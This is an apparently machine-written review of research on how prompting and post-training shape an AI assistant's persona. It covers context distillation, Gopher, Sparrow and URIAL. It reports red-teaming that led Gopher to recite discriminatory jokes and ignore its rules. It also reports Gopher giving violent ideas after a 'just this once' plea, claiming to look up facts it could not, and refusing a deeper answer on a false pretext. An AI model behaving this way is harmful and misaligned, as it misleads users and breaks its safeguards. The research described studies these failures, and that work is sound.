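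Ye and colleagues also reversed the divergence, to D_KL(p_θ || p₀). The 2021 version weights each token by the teacher's probability, so the student is penalized most for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Reversing it weights each token by the student's probability, which shifts the largest penalties to tokens that the student makes much more likely than the teacher does. In the invented example, the total falls only from 0.59 to 0.55 nats, but the row for "anything else", which contains the stray continuations in which a persona tends to get lost, rises from −0.07 to +0.28.

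Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 59.4% of medical questions correctly without the prompt written for them and 66.4% with it. Distillation on the teacher's text raised this to 71.0%, and distillation on the student's own text raised it to 76.3%. At classifying harmful content, the same model scored about 83% with either method. Both students beat their prompted teacher, which would not be expected from the loss alone, possibly because they had trained on questions of the same kind as the test. These results show that distillation can carry a prompt's benefits into the weights, but the tests measure accuracy on short tasks, not how long a character would last.

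### What distillation adds to a persona's stability

The clearest benefit of context distillation is that nobody can forget to send the prompt. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) studied Paul, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 that got its name and character from a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. A software fault sent Paul's description on the first turn only. After one or more automated check-in messages, 37 of 40 such sessions went wrong; for example, the agent treated Paul as somebody else. None of the 20 sessions that received the description on every turn went wrong. In a follow-up, ten agents without the description chatted normally, but all ten called themselves Claude when asked who they were.

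Those agents still had a trained identity without their prompts. A base model without its prompt goes back to predicting text in general, so distillation gives it a default identity it would otherwise lack.

A prompt can also lose influence while it is still in the context. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) traces this to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token counts towards the next prediction. As the text grows, the prompt's share of attention shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length. In Pythia-160m, a very small base model, boosting attention to the prompt slowed this loss of influence but made predictions slightly worse. Weights are not diluted in this way, because the model applies all of them at every token.

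The distillation loss does not guarantee that a persona will last. A student that matched its teacher perfectly on texts of every length would also fade as the teacher does. If distilled personas last longer, the student must differ from the teacher in a way that helps. Training on short texts could produce such a difference, because the student would learn the prompt's effect before it fades and might then apply it at any length. Bhargava and colleagues also attribute the longer-lasting personas to the lossiness of distillation. On a benchmark for persona drift, their distilled models kept a nearly constant persona through long dialogues, while the prompted versions declined. Their starting model, a version of Llama 3, already spoke as an AI assistant before distillation.

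In *OSPD*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested longer conversations by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to play characters from books. The teacher's prompt contained a character profile of about 2,000 tokens, while the student's contained a 100-token summary. During training, the student generated its own side of dialogues up to 40 turns long. Between turn 10 and turn 60, the student's consistency score fell from 88.2 to 83.0. The score fell from 82 to 60 for supervised fine-tuning on character dialogues, and from 86 to 74 for reinforcement learning for consistency. Xu and colleagues think the long training dialogues taught the student to recover from small lapses.

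This is good evidence that distillation can slow drift, but the recipe is no longer a borderline case of working without fine-tuning. The training included ordinary fine-tuning on curated dialogues, and another model, GPT-5.1, discarded dialogues in which the student strayed too far from its character. The prompt text also still mattered, since the student reached only 86% of its full-profile performance when given just the summary.

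A student that perfectly matches the prompted model resists a user who pushes against the persona no better than that model does. In the earlier example of the courteous helper, such a student would start with the helper's weight at 0.72 without any transcript, but the insults would still lower it to 0.19.

One way to do that, which Bhargava and colleagues found, is to give the distilled model its old prompt again, use the result as a new teacher, and repeat. In the example, this would count the same transcript twice, with the same effect as a second, independent one, so the persona would become firmer without any new information about it. But in *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that restoring the prompt lowered the distilled model's accuracy in 8 of their 14 set-ups. The model often got questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the prompt. The usual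 loss trains only the behavior without the prompt, so it doesn't constrain the behavior with it. Adding a penalty that keeps the two behaviors close reduced the harm in 12 of the 14 set-ups.

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) directly tested how well personas resist instructions to drop them. In *Open Character Training*, they gave three small assistant-tuned models eleven personas, such as "sarcastic" and "poetic". Their distillation method is related to the 2021 one. A different, larger model played each persona from a written description, and direct preference optimization trained the student to prefer those answers to its own. When users told the models to stop role-playing, those with a persona only in the system prompt often reverted to a generic helpful assistant. The trained personas held up better on average.

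In a harder test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual style, and the trained model had to continue after the user said "Tell me more." A classifier then tried to recognize the persona. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma after distillation alone. After further training on text the models had written about their own character, the scores were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. A single out-of-character reply can still make a distilled model drop its persona, and the further training helps prevent this.

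How well a persona distills also depends on the model. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a cautious character that all four models followed easily as a prompt. The two Gemma students came close to their prompted teachers, but the two Qwen students improved much less. The Gemma models barely changed over the first few million tokens of training and then improved sharply, so a researcher who stopped early could have mistaken too little training for a failure of the method.

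All of these persona experiments started from assistant-tuned models, where a prompted character can slip back into the assistant persona from post-training. A base model prompted to act as the HHH assistant could instead slip into the voice of a forum poster, a novelist or anyone else in the pretraining data. The effects may therefore differ in size in a base model. A direct test would distill the fourteen conversations into a recent base model, hold conversations of at least fifty turns with the distilled and prompted versions, and periodically ask both what they are.

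Later training can also change a persona that has been trained into the weights. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), models that had learned safe behavior were then trained on 60,000 samples of chemistry text. The success rate of a standard set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and mixing 3,000 of the earlier safety examples into the chemistry data brought it back to about 2%. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) used context distillation as one of three stages of character training, and found that later rewards for breaking the character's rules overrode much of that training, though some traits survived. A developer who relies on a prompt can reuse it with the retrained model, although that model may respond to it differently.

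## DeepMind's prompted Gopher and the trained Sparrow

In 2021 DeepMind wrote a dialogue prompt for Gopher that was much shorter than the HHH prompt. In it the assistant tells the user that it is a language model, whereas the assistant in the HHH prompt never explains what it is. In 2022 DeepMind gave a newer base model, Chinchilla, a dialogue prompt too, then trained it with human feedback to make an assistant called Sparrow. Sparrow can therefore be compared with a prompted version of the same base model, which is possible for few early assistants.

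### What the prompt tells Gopher about itself

The prompt takes up about 800 of the 2,048 tokens that Gopher was trained to read at once. Its first paragraph introduces a human called User and "a highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI assistant, called Gopher", which is described as always truthful and built to be "respectful, polite and inclusive". A sample conversation of thirteen exchanges follows. The real user's first message continues that conversation, so the user is talking to a character who has already been answering questions.

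Several of the sample answers take the place of rules. In them, Gopher declines to say whether Joe Biden is a better president than "the last guy" and asks the user to rephrase a string of random letters. It also completes "Man is to doctor as woman is to" with "doctor", and tells a user with a tingling leg to see a doctor.

The sample user also asks Gopher about itself. When asked "Where are you?", Gopher replies that it is running inside a big data center, on more than one machine. When asked "How do you work?", it replies, "I am a large language model, trained with deep learning", and explains that it predicts the next word from the words before it. In the earlier Bayesian example's terms, Gopher's replies are strong evidence that the courteous helper is a machine, and they appear a few hundred tokens before the real conversation starts.

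The prompt is right about what the speaker is, but it misstates why the speaker behaves as it does. According to the prompt, Gopher was trained not to have opinions on political, social or religious issues, but its only training was in predicting text. The prompt also claims that Gopher's creators paid special attention to avoiding biased answers about men and women, yet Rae and colleagues found in their own tests that gender and occupation bias still affected the model. It ends by describing Gopher as a genius that can do "pretty much anything", so long as it's safe and inclusive.

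### Good and bad conversations

Without a prompt, Gopher continued a bare question with a diary entry, a blog post or more questions. With the prompt, it answered a question about cell biology with some basic facts and stayed on the subject for seven more exchanges, ending with a correct link to a Wikipedia article on a dangerous strain of *E. coli*. It made one clear mistake, giving "prokaryotes" as the name for single-celled organisms, although many, including yeast, are not prokaryotes. In another run with nearly the same questions, it gave the correct term, "unicellular organisms".

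The program around the model helped keep Gopher in its role. It used a stop sequence and nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, here 80%. This excludes unlikely tokens that can lead a prompted model to switch to another kind of document.

Neither measure ensures that the answers are true. In one conversation, Gopher confidently named Naomi Osaka as the winner of the 2021 women's US Open (it was Emma Raducanu), denied that South America has a French-speaking country, and gave 2 as the value of e^(iπ) + 1, which is 0. Asked whether it had any uncertainty about these answers, it said no. DeepMind had assembled Gopher's training data by November 2020, so the model could not have known who won the 2021 tournament, and the honest answer was to say so. Throughout the conversation, Gopher still took its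 turns properly and was polite and brief.

Gopher also made the kind of false claims about its abilities that worried Askell and colleagues. When a user asked about the history of Prague Castle, Gopher said it wasn't sure it had learned this and offered to look it up. The user agreed, and Gopher produced a date and two kings as if it had looked them up, though it had no way to do so. A few lines later it made the same offer about the first Czech president. Telling the model that it was a language model in a data center evidently did not stop it from offering to do what a helpful person with a browser could do.

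One of the paper's authors held all these conversations with Gopher and picked them to illustrate particular strengths and faults, so they can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds or fails. Rae and colleagues say only that successes and failures were both common. They warn that the prompted system is "still just a language model", and that the prompt changes which responses are likely without making them consistently reliable or factual.

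### How well the claim to be an AI held up

Two of the conversations open with the user asking, in the same words, whether Gopher likes dinosaurs. In one, Gopher replies that it likes them a lot and that, as an AI, it has to know about them. In the other, it says it's amazing "that we're descended from them", and when the user doubts this, it says that dinosaurs evolved into birds and that humans are descended from birds. This second reply reads like a person's, even though the prompt had just shown Gopher saying it was a giant language model. An AI might also say "we" loosely, though, as people do.

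In a harder case, the user asks Gopher to pretend to be Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician. Gopher gives her year of birth, names Lord Byron as "my father" and describes Charles Babbage as a friend of the family. Then the user tells it to stop pretending and asks what it is. It answers that it is a lot of things, including a giant language model, a sophisticated AI assistant and "a giant brain". The assistant persona survived several turns written in someone else's voice, as a stable persona should. However, the user explicitly cued Gopher to return to it, and this is only one example.

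Gopher could also use its self-description as an excuse not to answer. It gave a decent explanation of BatchNorm, a technique for training neural networks, but when the user pressed for a deeper one, it declined, saying that it was a language model and not trained to do maths. When asked for a rhyming poem about AI, it replied "I think I would prefer to sing you a song" in one run and wrote a long poem in another. Like the modesty in the HHH prompt, such remarks are not a guide to the model's real limits.

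Gopher was also inconsistent with harmful requests. Asked how to make someone's life hell, it once called this a horrible question and suggested that the user see a psychologist or psychiatrist. In another run, it first objected that this sounded unkind, but after the user said it was OK "just this once", it offered two cruel ideas, the second of which ended in killing the victim.

### Toxicity across model sizes

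The team measured toxicity in six models, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, by scoring their text with Perspective API, a widely used classifier of rude or disrespectful comments. When the models simply continued sentences from the web, toxic openings led to more toxic continuations. Larger models matched the tone of the opening more closely, a trend that held up to about 7 billion parameters.

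For the prompted models, Rae and colleagues instead used 2,000 questions, 500 from each of four levels of toxicity, and drew 25 replies to each. Toxicity no longer rose with model size. From 117 million parameters upward, it tended to fall slightly, except after the most toxic questions. They suggest that larger models take better account of the prompt, including its words about being polite and respectful. They also see a similar result at Anthropic as a sign that the effect does not depend on one model or one classifier.

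That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate it, because the type of input changed along with the prompt. The plain models continued sentence openings, while the prompted ones answered questions. People asked a rude question in an interview mostly don't answer rudely, even if they never promised to be polite, so a conversational prompt that didn't mention politeness might have had much of the same effect.

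The test was also easy, with one toxic message and one reply. In parallel work that Rae and colleagues describe, Ethan Perez and others used Gopher itself to generate the attacks. These got the prompted model to recite discriminatory jokes, insult the user and elaborate on inappropriate desires. Sometimes it began a reply with "[Ignoring your request to not discuss political, social, and religious issues.]" and then discussed them. A base model processes the instruction as a line in a document, and documents in which one person states a rule and another breaks it are fairly common.

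### A tie with fine-tuning on dialogue

The paper also describes a version of Gopher fine-tuned on conversations. The team searched their web data for passages of at least six paragraphs with two alternating speaker labels, as in a printed interview, and trained Gopher further on about 5 billion tokens of this text. Raters then held conversations in which they chose at every turn between a reply from this model and one from the prompted Gopher. To the team's surprise, raters preferred each model half the time across 1,400 ratings, give or take about four percentage points.

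The tie is limited evidence about fine-tuning. Both models were given the 800-token prompt, so nobody tested whether fine-tuning could replace it. The extra dialogues came from the same collection of web pages as the pretraining data and must have been mostly conversations between people. Training on more such text taught Gopher little about how an AI assistant should behave, and it probably made little difference once the prompt had set up the conversation. InstructGPT, which did beat a prompted GPT-3, was trained on data made for the purpose.

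The researchers in that study fixed in advance which model's replies would continue the conversation, whatever the rater chose. The prompted model gained no advantage from continuing its own text. Raters chose the fine-tuned model 50% of the time when the prompted model's replies continued the conversation, and 49% of the time when the fine-tuned model's replies did.

### From a prompted Chinchilla to Sparrow

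Rae and colleagues argued that developers should address many harms after pretraining, because they pretrain large models so rarely that mistakes in pretraining are slow to correct. DeepMind took this approach with Sparrow, starting from Chinchilla with a dialogue prompt. Chinchilla is smaller than Gopher but was trained on more text.

DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) describes training Sparrow with two kinds of human judgment. Participants chose their favorite of several answers, and their choices were used to train a reward model. DeepMind also wrote rules, such as not making threats or hateful comments, and asked participants to trick the model into breaking them. A second model learned from these conversations to recognize when a rule was broken. Reinforcement learning then trained Sparrow to give answers that scored well with both models.

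Some of the rules bar the assistant from claiming a human identity, a body or a life history. In one published sample, a user who has been asking about the International Space Station asks whether Sparrow would go to space. Sparrow replies that it is a computer program and not a person, so it can't go anywhere. DeepMind counted claims to be human as failures and trained against them.

Participants who tried to trick the trained Sparrow into breaking its rules succeeded 8% of the time. According to DeepMind, the original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often, which would be about one attempt in four. So with the prompt alone, the model followed the rules in most of the attacks, and training removed about two thirds of the remaining failures.

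This comparison is better evidence about post-training than one between two unrelated assistants, because Sparrow started as the prompted model and was then trained on feedback, so both have the same number of parameters and the same pretraining corpus. Sparrow was also trained to search the web with Google and show evidence for its answers. Search probably has little effect on whether an assistant claims to have a body, but it may have helped Sparrow follow other rules.

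Sparrow's manner also suggests that much of its character was in place before the training. When asked how to hotwire a car, Sparrow replies that it was trained not to give advice that could lead to breaking the law, then offers to answer another question. Gopher's prompt contains almost the same reply to the question about Biden, including the closing offer. The claim to have been trained this way was fictional in Gopher's prompt but true of Sparrow.

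### What the factor of three leaves open

The 8% rate was measured while people were trying to trick the model. Most users aren't trying to make an assistant claim it had a childhood, so either model would presumably do so less often with them, but how much less is unknown. Trick questions also barely test for drift over a long, friendly conversation, which is a separate problem.

The total also counts insults, bad legal advice and claims to have a body as broken rules, so a threefold drop overall could include a large drop in claims to be human or almost none.

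DeepMind chose the rules first, trained Sparrow on people's judgments about those rules, and then measured how often it broke them. That is a sensible way to build a product, but as a test of what training adds in general, it favors the trained model, which was tested on the same rules it was trained to follow. If the prompted model used a prompt like Gopher's, it was not given the list of rules. Gopher's prompt includes one short sentence on respect, politeness and inclusiveness, and no rule against claiming to have a body. Some of the gap may therefore come from what the prompt left out. Listing every rule in the prompt, with an example of each, would have been a stronger baseline.

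Later work gives some reason to think a better prompt would have helped. In *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023) chose new examples for every conversation. Given an unsafe message, their program searched 42,000 conversations for similar ones in which someone had responded well, and placed up to ten of them in the prompt. They worked mainly with OPT, a family of openly available base models. A safety classifier accepted more of the replies when the prompt contained more examples. On one of the two sets of unsafe messages, similar examples worked better than random ones.

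Human judges compared the 30-billion-parameter OPT with and without ten such examples. On that same set, they found the version with examples more prosocial in 71% of cases and the plain version more prosocial in 9%; the rest were ties. The version with examples also beat BlenderBot 3, a chatbot of the same size trained for dialogue, by 79% to 4%. So in 2023 a base model with a well-chosen prompt could outdo at least one trained system on this kind of safety. However, the judges more often found plain OPT more engaging on these messages, by 46% to 35%, a drawback that Meade and colleagues play down. On the other set, they found the version with examples more engaging as well.

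The prompt in these experiments introduces "a conversation between two persons" and labels the speakers Person 1 and Person 2. A base model can evidently learn to respond decently to abuse while playing a human, so good safety results don't imply that a prompted model will correctly describe itself as an AI. The conversations were also at most two turns long.

### Base models since 2022

Gopher's training text dates from two years before the release of ChatGPT, so it contained no examples of real assistants of this kind to help the model fill in what its prompt left out. That may be why the persona slipped so readily into saying "we" and offering to look things up.

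Developers now train base models on far more text, much of it collected since chatbots became common. Context windows are also long enough for a prompt to hold all of DeepMind's rules and dozens of examples of each. With these models, prompting and training are harder to compare than they were with Gopher and Sparrow. A base model given Gopher's 800-token prompt today would match it to real conversations with ChatGPT and Claude in its training data, and the behavior of those assistants already reflects the kind of training Sparrow received.

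## Short prompts on later base models: URIAL and its retests

By 2023, developers were releasing strong base models along with assistant-tuned versions, so anyone could compare prompting with post-training on the same base model. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, using a prompt called URIAL that is about a seventh as long as the HHH prompt. They concluded that a good base model with URIAL could match or beat its tuned version. Later tests partly support this for the first answer in a conversation, but the prompted models do much worse on the second.

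### What the prompt contains

URIAL has a short preamble followed by example questions and answers under the headings "# Query:" and "# Answer:". The default version has three examples and uses 1,011 tokens. The one-example version uses 543 tokens, and the eight-example version uses 2,026.

The preamble introduces "a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant (you)". Lin and colleagues took much of the rest from the system prompt of Llama-2-chat, an assistant-tuned model from Meta. The preamble instructs the assistant to be helpful, respectful and honest, to write well-structured answers in an engaging tone, and to avoid harmful content even when it might help the user.

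The prompt describes the speaker only with the words "AI assistant (you)". In the first example, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole some money, and the assistant declines and suggests talking to someone. In the second, the user casts the assistant as a detective who wants a confession, and the answer begins, "Hello! As a detective, it's important". The third answer lists kinds of renewable energy. The assistant doesn't call itself an AI in any of these answers, and URIAL has no exchange like the one in Gopher's prompt where the user asks, "How do you work?"

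The "R" in URIAL stands for "restyled". Lin and colleagues rewrote the answers in ChatGPT's style, with a greeting, usually a numbered list, and a closing remark that often offers more help. They chose this style after comparing base models with tuned ones token by token.

### Ranking the tuned model's tokens

In the comparison, a tuned model, such as Llama-2-7b-chat, first answers a question by always choosing its most likely next token. For each position in the answer, the researchers then give the base model the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and check where it ranks the tuned model's next token among all possible tokens. The position is "unshifted" if the base model ranks that token first, "marginal" if second or third, and "shifted" if lower.

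In one of their examples, the question is who created Superman. The tuned model names Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, "two American comic book artists", giving "artists" a probability of 48%. At that position, the base model ranks "writers" first, at 58%, and "artists" third, at 13%. The position therefore counts as marginal, although post-training more than tripled the probability of the chosen word.

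Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal, and 7.8% were shifted. In three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, the shifted share was between roughly 5% and 8%. Words that carry facts were mostly unshifted. The shifted tokens were often openings such as "Hello" and "Thank", connecting words such as "However", and refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot". Shifts were also more common near the start of an answer.

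Lin and colleagues took this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Chunting Zhou and colleagues had proposed it earlier in 2023, after fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples and getting a capable assistant. They wrote that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that post-training teaches it which formats to use with users. If this is right, a prompt that supplies the format should achieve much of what post-training does.

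### Why a few tokens can matter so much

Post-training can change an answer substantially even if it shifts only a small share of the tokens. In an answer of 300 tokens, 7.8% is about 23 tokens, and each of them changes the text that the model has to continue. The ranking method hides this because the base model is always given the tuned model's words. After "I'm sorry, but I", a base model will probably continue with a refusal, but it might never have written "I'm sorry" itself. When Lin and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b harmful requests in a plain template with no examples, it scored 1.57 out of 5 for safety, compared with 5.00 for its tuned version.

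*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) tested the effect of such tokens by swapping them between the base model Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The two models' predictions were almost identical at more than 98% of positions. While the base model solved competition problems, the team took the next token from the trained model wherever their predictions clearly differed. Replacing about 4% of the tokens raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. In the reverse experiment, putting the base model's choices into about 5% of positions in the trained model's solutions lowered accuracy back to 8%.

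Where the two models' predictions differed, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time. Lin and colleagues' method would therefore have counted most of these decisive positions as unshifted or marginal. The experiment used mathematics problems, where one bad step can ruin a solution, but a persona also has decisive positions, such as whether an answer to a harmful request begins with "Sure" or "Sorry".

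These results still support the view that the base model already has most of the ability, and two other papers fit this view. *Nudging* (2024) repeated the ranking analysis on larger models, found that base models disagree with their tuned versions mostly where the base models are uncertain, and inserted the tuned model's tokens at those points. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a small tuned model supplied single words whenever a 70-billion-parameter base model was unsure. Most of these words came early in the answer, and a few were enough to narrow the base model's output to the range typical of tuned models.

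However, in all of these experiments a trained model could supply the right word at the point in the answer where it was needed, whereas a prompt is fixed before the answer begins.

### The original scores

Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 scored the answers to ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the answers to harmful requests for safety. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for its tuned version. Llama-2-70b with URIAL also scored higher than its tuned version (4.74 to 4.67), but the smaller Llama-2-7b with URIAL scored lower than its tuned version (4.33 to 4.47).

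The style of the examples made a large difference. Llama-2-7b averaged 2.90 with no examples and 3.18 with plainly written ones. Choosing examples similar to each question from a collection of 800,000 raised this to 3.72, still well below the 4.33 the model reached with URIAL's three fixed examples.

People saw less difference than one might expect from the scores. In 100 comparisons between the two versions of Mistral-7B, they preferred the prompted one in 20% and the tuned one in 8.9%, and called the rest ties.

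The test also barely separated good models. GPT-4 scored about 4.8, barely more than Llama-2-70b with URIAL. In one published example, a user asked for a twist for a murder mystery. The tuned Llama-2-70b refused to promote "harmful or illegal activities", a failure caused by post-training. The prompted base model offered ten twists, but the last six all begin "The killer is revealed to be someone who was". The judge gave this answer full marks for depth, praising its "10 unique ideas".

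Mistral-7B's first tuned version was also a fairly weak baseline. *RIDE* (2025) selects and restyles examples more systematically. It again found that a prompted base model could beat its tuned version, this time on three datasets, but it used the same Mistral pair.

### The second turn

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) retested URIAL on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers to 80 questions and their follow-ups from 1 to 10. The study compared nine base models, including a GPT-4 base model that OpenAI made available to the researchers, with their tuned versions. The table shows six of the nine pairs.

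| Model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompted model outscored the tuned one on the first turn only in the first two rows, and never on the second. Lin and colleagues had used the base models from those two rows in their own tests. Across all nine pairs, the tuned models led by an average of 0.84 points on the first turn and 2.04 on the second.

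A stronger base model did not fix this. GPT-4's base model had the second-best first-turn score of the nine prompted models but fell to 5.04 on the follow-ups, below Llama-2-70B. Its scores by subject suggest that it had trouble acting as an assistant more than it lacked ability. Over both turns, it scored fairly close to the tuned GPT-4 in mathematics (5.98 against 6.80) but far below it in the humanities (5.93 against 9.95), where even the far weaker Llama-2-7B scored 8.08 with URIAL.

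Lin and colleagues published a conversation to show that URIAL can handle several turns, but it also illustrates some of what goes wrong. A user asks the prompted Llama-2-7b for a Bloody Mary recipe, then for ways to make the drink more special. The model starts its second answer with "Hello!" It responds to the user's thanks with just "You're welcome!", but when the user asks for a name for the drink, it says "Hello!" again and gives a numbered list of ten. Seven are "The Bloody Mary", alone or with another word added. The model takes its turns properly and stays polite, but it keeps returning to the form of the prompt's examples, each of which is a single question from a new user.

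### How much of the gap comes from the prompt

Zhao and colleagues suspected that the single-turn examples were partly responsible for the low second-turn scores, and several of their experiments support this. With Mistral-7B-v0.2, adding more of URIAL's examples raised the first-turn score and lowered the second. With all three examples, the base model scored slightly worse on follow-ups than with no prompt, 5.55 against 5.68. URIAL also lowered the second-turn score of the tuned version of the same model, from 7.18 to 6.48. That version had already been post-trained, so the prompt itself must cause some of the harm.

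The researchers then gave the base models two-turn examples, with follow-up questions and answers written by GPT-4o. In the best arrangement, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.71 and Mistral-7B-v0.2's from 5.55 to 6.31. These gains closed a little over half the gap to the tuned version for Llama and a little under half for Mistral. The figures slightly overstate the improvement because they come from the best of several arrangements tried on the same test.

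The rest of the gap could still come from a poor prompt, but another experiment suggests that a base model generalizes better from examples when it is fine-tuned on them than when they are in its prompt. Zhao and colleagues took single-turn examples from one high-quality dataset and tried both methods. With up to about 50 examples, both gave Mistral-7B-v0.2 nearly the same first-turn score. On follow-up turns, which none of the examples included, the fine-tuned model's score rose as the number of examples grew, while the prompted model's score fell.

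Measurements of the models' predictions may help explain this. The researchers used Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure from context distillation, to compare the plain base model with its prompted and fine-tuned versions. The prompt strongly changed the predictions for the first few tokens of an answer, but the divergence then fell to almost zero. Fine-tuning, even on only three examples, changed the predictions throughout the answer. Once an answer is under way, the base model can infer from the text so far how to continue, so the prompt has little further effect. This works well if the answer starts in the right way, but in a follow-up turn the single-turn examples suggest the wrong start.

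Tuned models also do worse in longer conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) cites a study in which 15 tuned models did substantially worse when users revealed a problem over several turns instead of all at once. Removing the models' earlier answers recovered part of the loss, because those answers had sometimes made later ones worse. On MT-Bench, the tuned models' scores fell by an average of 0.63 points from the first turn to the second, compared with 1.82 for the prompted models.

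MT-Bench stops after two turns, so it says nothing about whether a prompted persona would last for thirty.

### Settings that make a base model look steadier

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a program samples text from a model. At temperature 1, the program samples from the model's probabilities as they are, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token. Lin and colleagues used temperature 0 and a penalty on repeated tokens, which helps prevent loops.

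With these settings and no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first-turn questions, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Much of the prompt's apparent success therefore came from the settings. When Zhao and colleagues raised the temperature to 1 and let the model sample from all tokens, quality fell even with URIAL. The tuned model did about equally well at every setting.

URIAL's published scores come from temperature 0, so they give little idea of how often the persona would fail under ordinary sampling, which matters for any claim that a prompted persona is stable. In the invented example from the first section, the courteous helper had a weight of 0.72 after the polite transcript. At temperature 1, some other character would answer in more than a quarter of conversations. At temperature 0, the most likely character would usually answer, so the helper would seem almost certain to appear.

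### Smaller models and other languages

Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, reused Lin and colleagues' set of requests to test newer and smaller models from Meta's Llama 3 series and EuroLLM, a series built for European languages. The table gives the models' average scores in English, out of 5 and excluding safety.

| Model | No examples | URIAL | Tuned |
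|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 |

URIAL nearly matched post-training on EuroLLM 9B but fell far short on Llama 3.1 8B, even though the two base models are similar in size. A likely reason, according to Ponce and Etchegoyhen, is that the tuned Llama models had preference training and the tuned EuroLLM models did not. The gap between a prompted model and its tuned version depends on how good the post-training was, so a narrow gap doesn't always mean that the prompt works well.

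The prompt's effect on safety also varied with language. In English, the two larger models were about as safe with URIAL as with post-training. In Spanish, Llama with URIAL scored 1.24 points below its tuned version on safety, but with twelve examples instead of three it scored 4.85, close to the tuned version's 4.93. For Basque, the researchers used Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 trained further on Basque text. URIAL raised its average score from 2.98 to 3.99, and the tuned version reached 4.57.

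More examples did not always help. Twelve examples worked best in English for the larger models and put EuroLLM 9B slightly ahead of its tuned version. For Llama 3.2 1B, six helped a little, but twelve or more made the answers worse.

Ponce and Etchegoyhen also counted critical errors, because a judge may give a reasonable score to an unusable answer. They counted answers that ran to the 2,048-token limit without stopping and answers containing unrequested computer code. With no examples, Llama 3.2 1B made such errors in 23.75% of its English answers and EuroLLM 1.7B in 37%. URIAL reduced the rate for Llama 3.2 1B to 13.4%, still well above the tuned version's rate.

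These are failures of the dialogue format, the most basic kind of stability, and they happened in single-turn conversations. If each answer had an independent 13.4% risk of a critical error, only about one in four ten-turn conversations would be free of them. The risks are probably not independent, since an answer full of stray code makes more code likely in the next. Much larger base models should fail less often, as the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models did here.

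### Prompting the base models of 2025

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tested prompts on SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, two families of open models from 2025. They thought that the debate over the hypothesis had stalled because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial". Their solution was to measure how much information a person has to add to a model before it reaches a given score:

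C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }.

Here T is a task, δ is the target score, and P is a program that can use the model's weights θ. The complexity C is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target. A prompt, a set of training examples and a change to the weights can all be part of such a program, so the formula measures all three in bits. Nobody can compute C exactly, but the length of any program that reaches the target is an upper limit.

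Prompts gave the best results among the very shortest programs, but their gains were modest. One of these prompts was in the style of URIAL, with an explanation of the task and two examples. Fine-tuning did better at greater lengths. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as writing only in lowercase, the base version of Olmo 3 7B needed about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes, to reach its best score. For the post-trained models, adding more than about 10,000 bits made little difference.

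Three megabytes is tiny next to the roughly 24 terabytes of text in Olmo 3 7B's main pretraining stage, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues count this as support for the hypothesis. But it is far more than a prompt like URIAL contains. Since both readings fit the data, it is more useful to ask how much a prompt achieves than whether post-training is "superficial". The post-trained models also had an advantage on this test because their developers had included training data for it.

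*Represented but misread* (2026) limits the hypothesis in another way. It found that post-training mostly preserved how models represent a text but changed how they use it to answer a question, which affected the quality of their judgments. Some of the changes responsible were in the network's early layers, so they affected more than the format of the output.

### Scores that ignore what the speaker is

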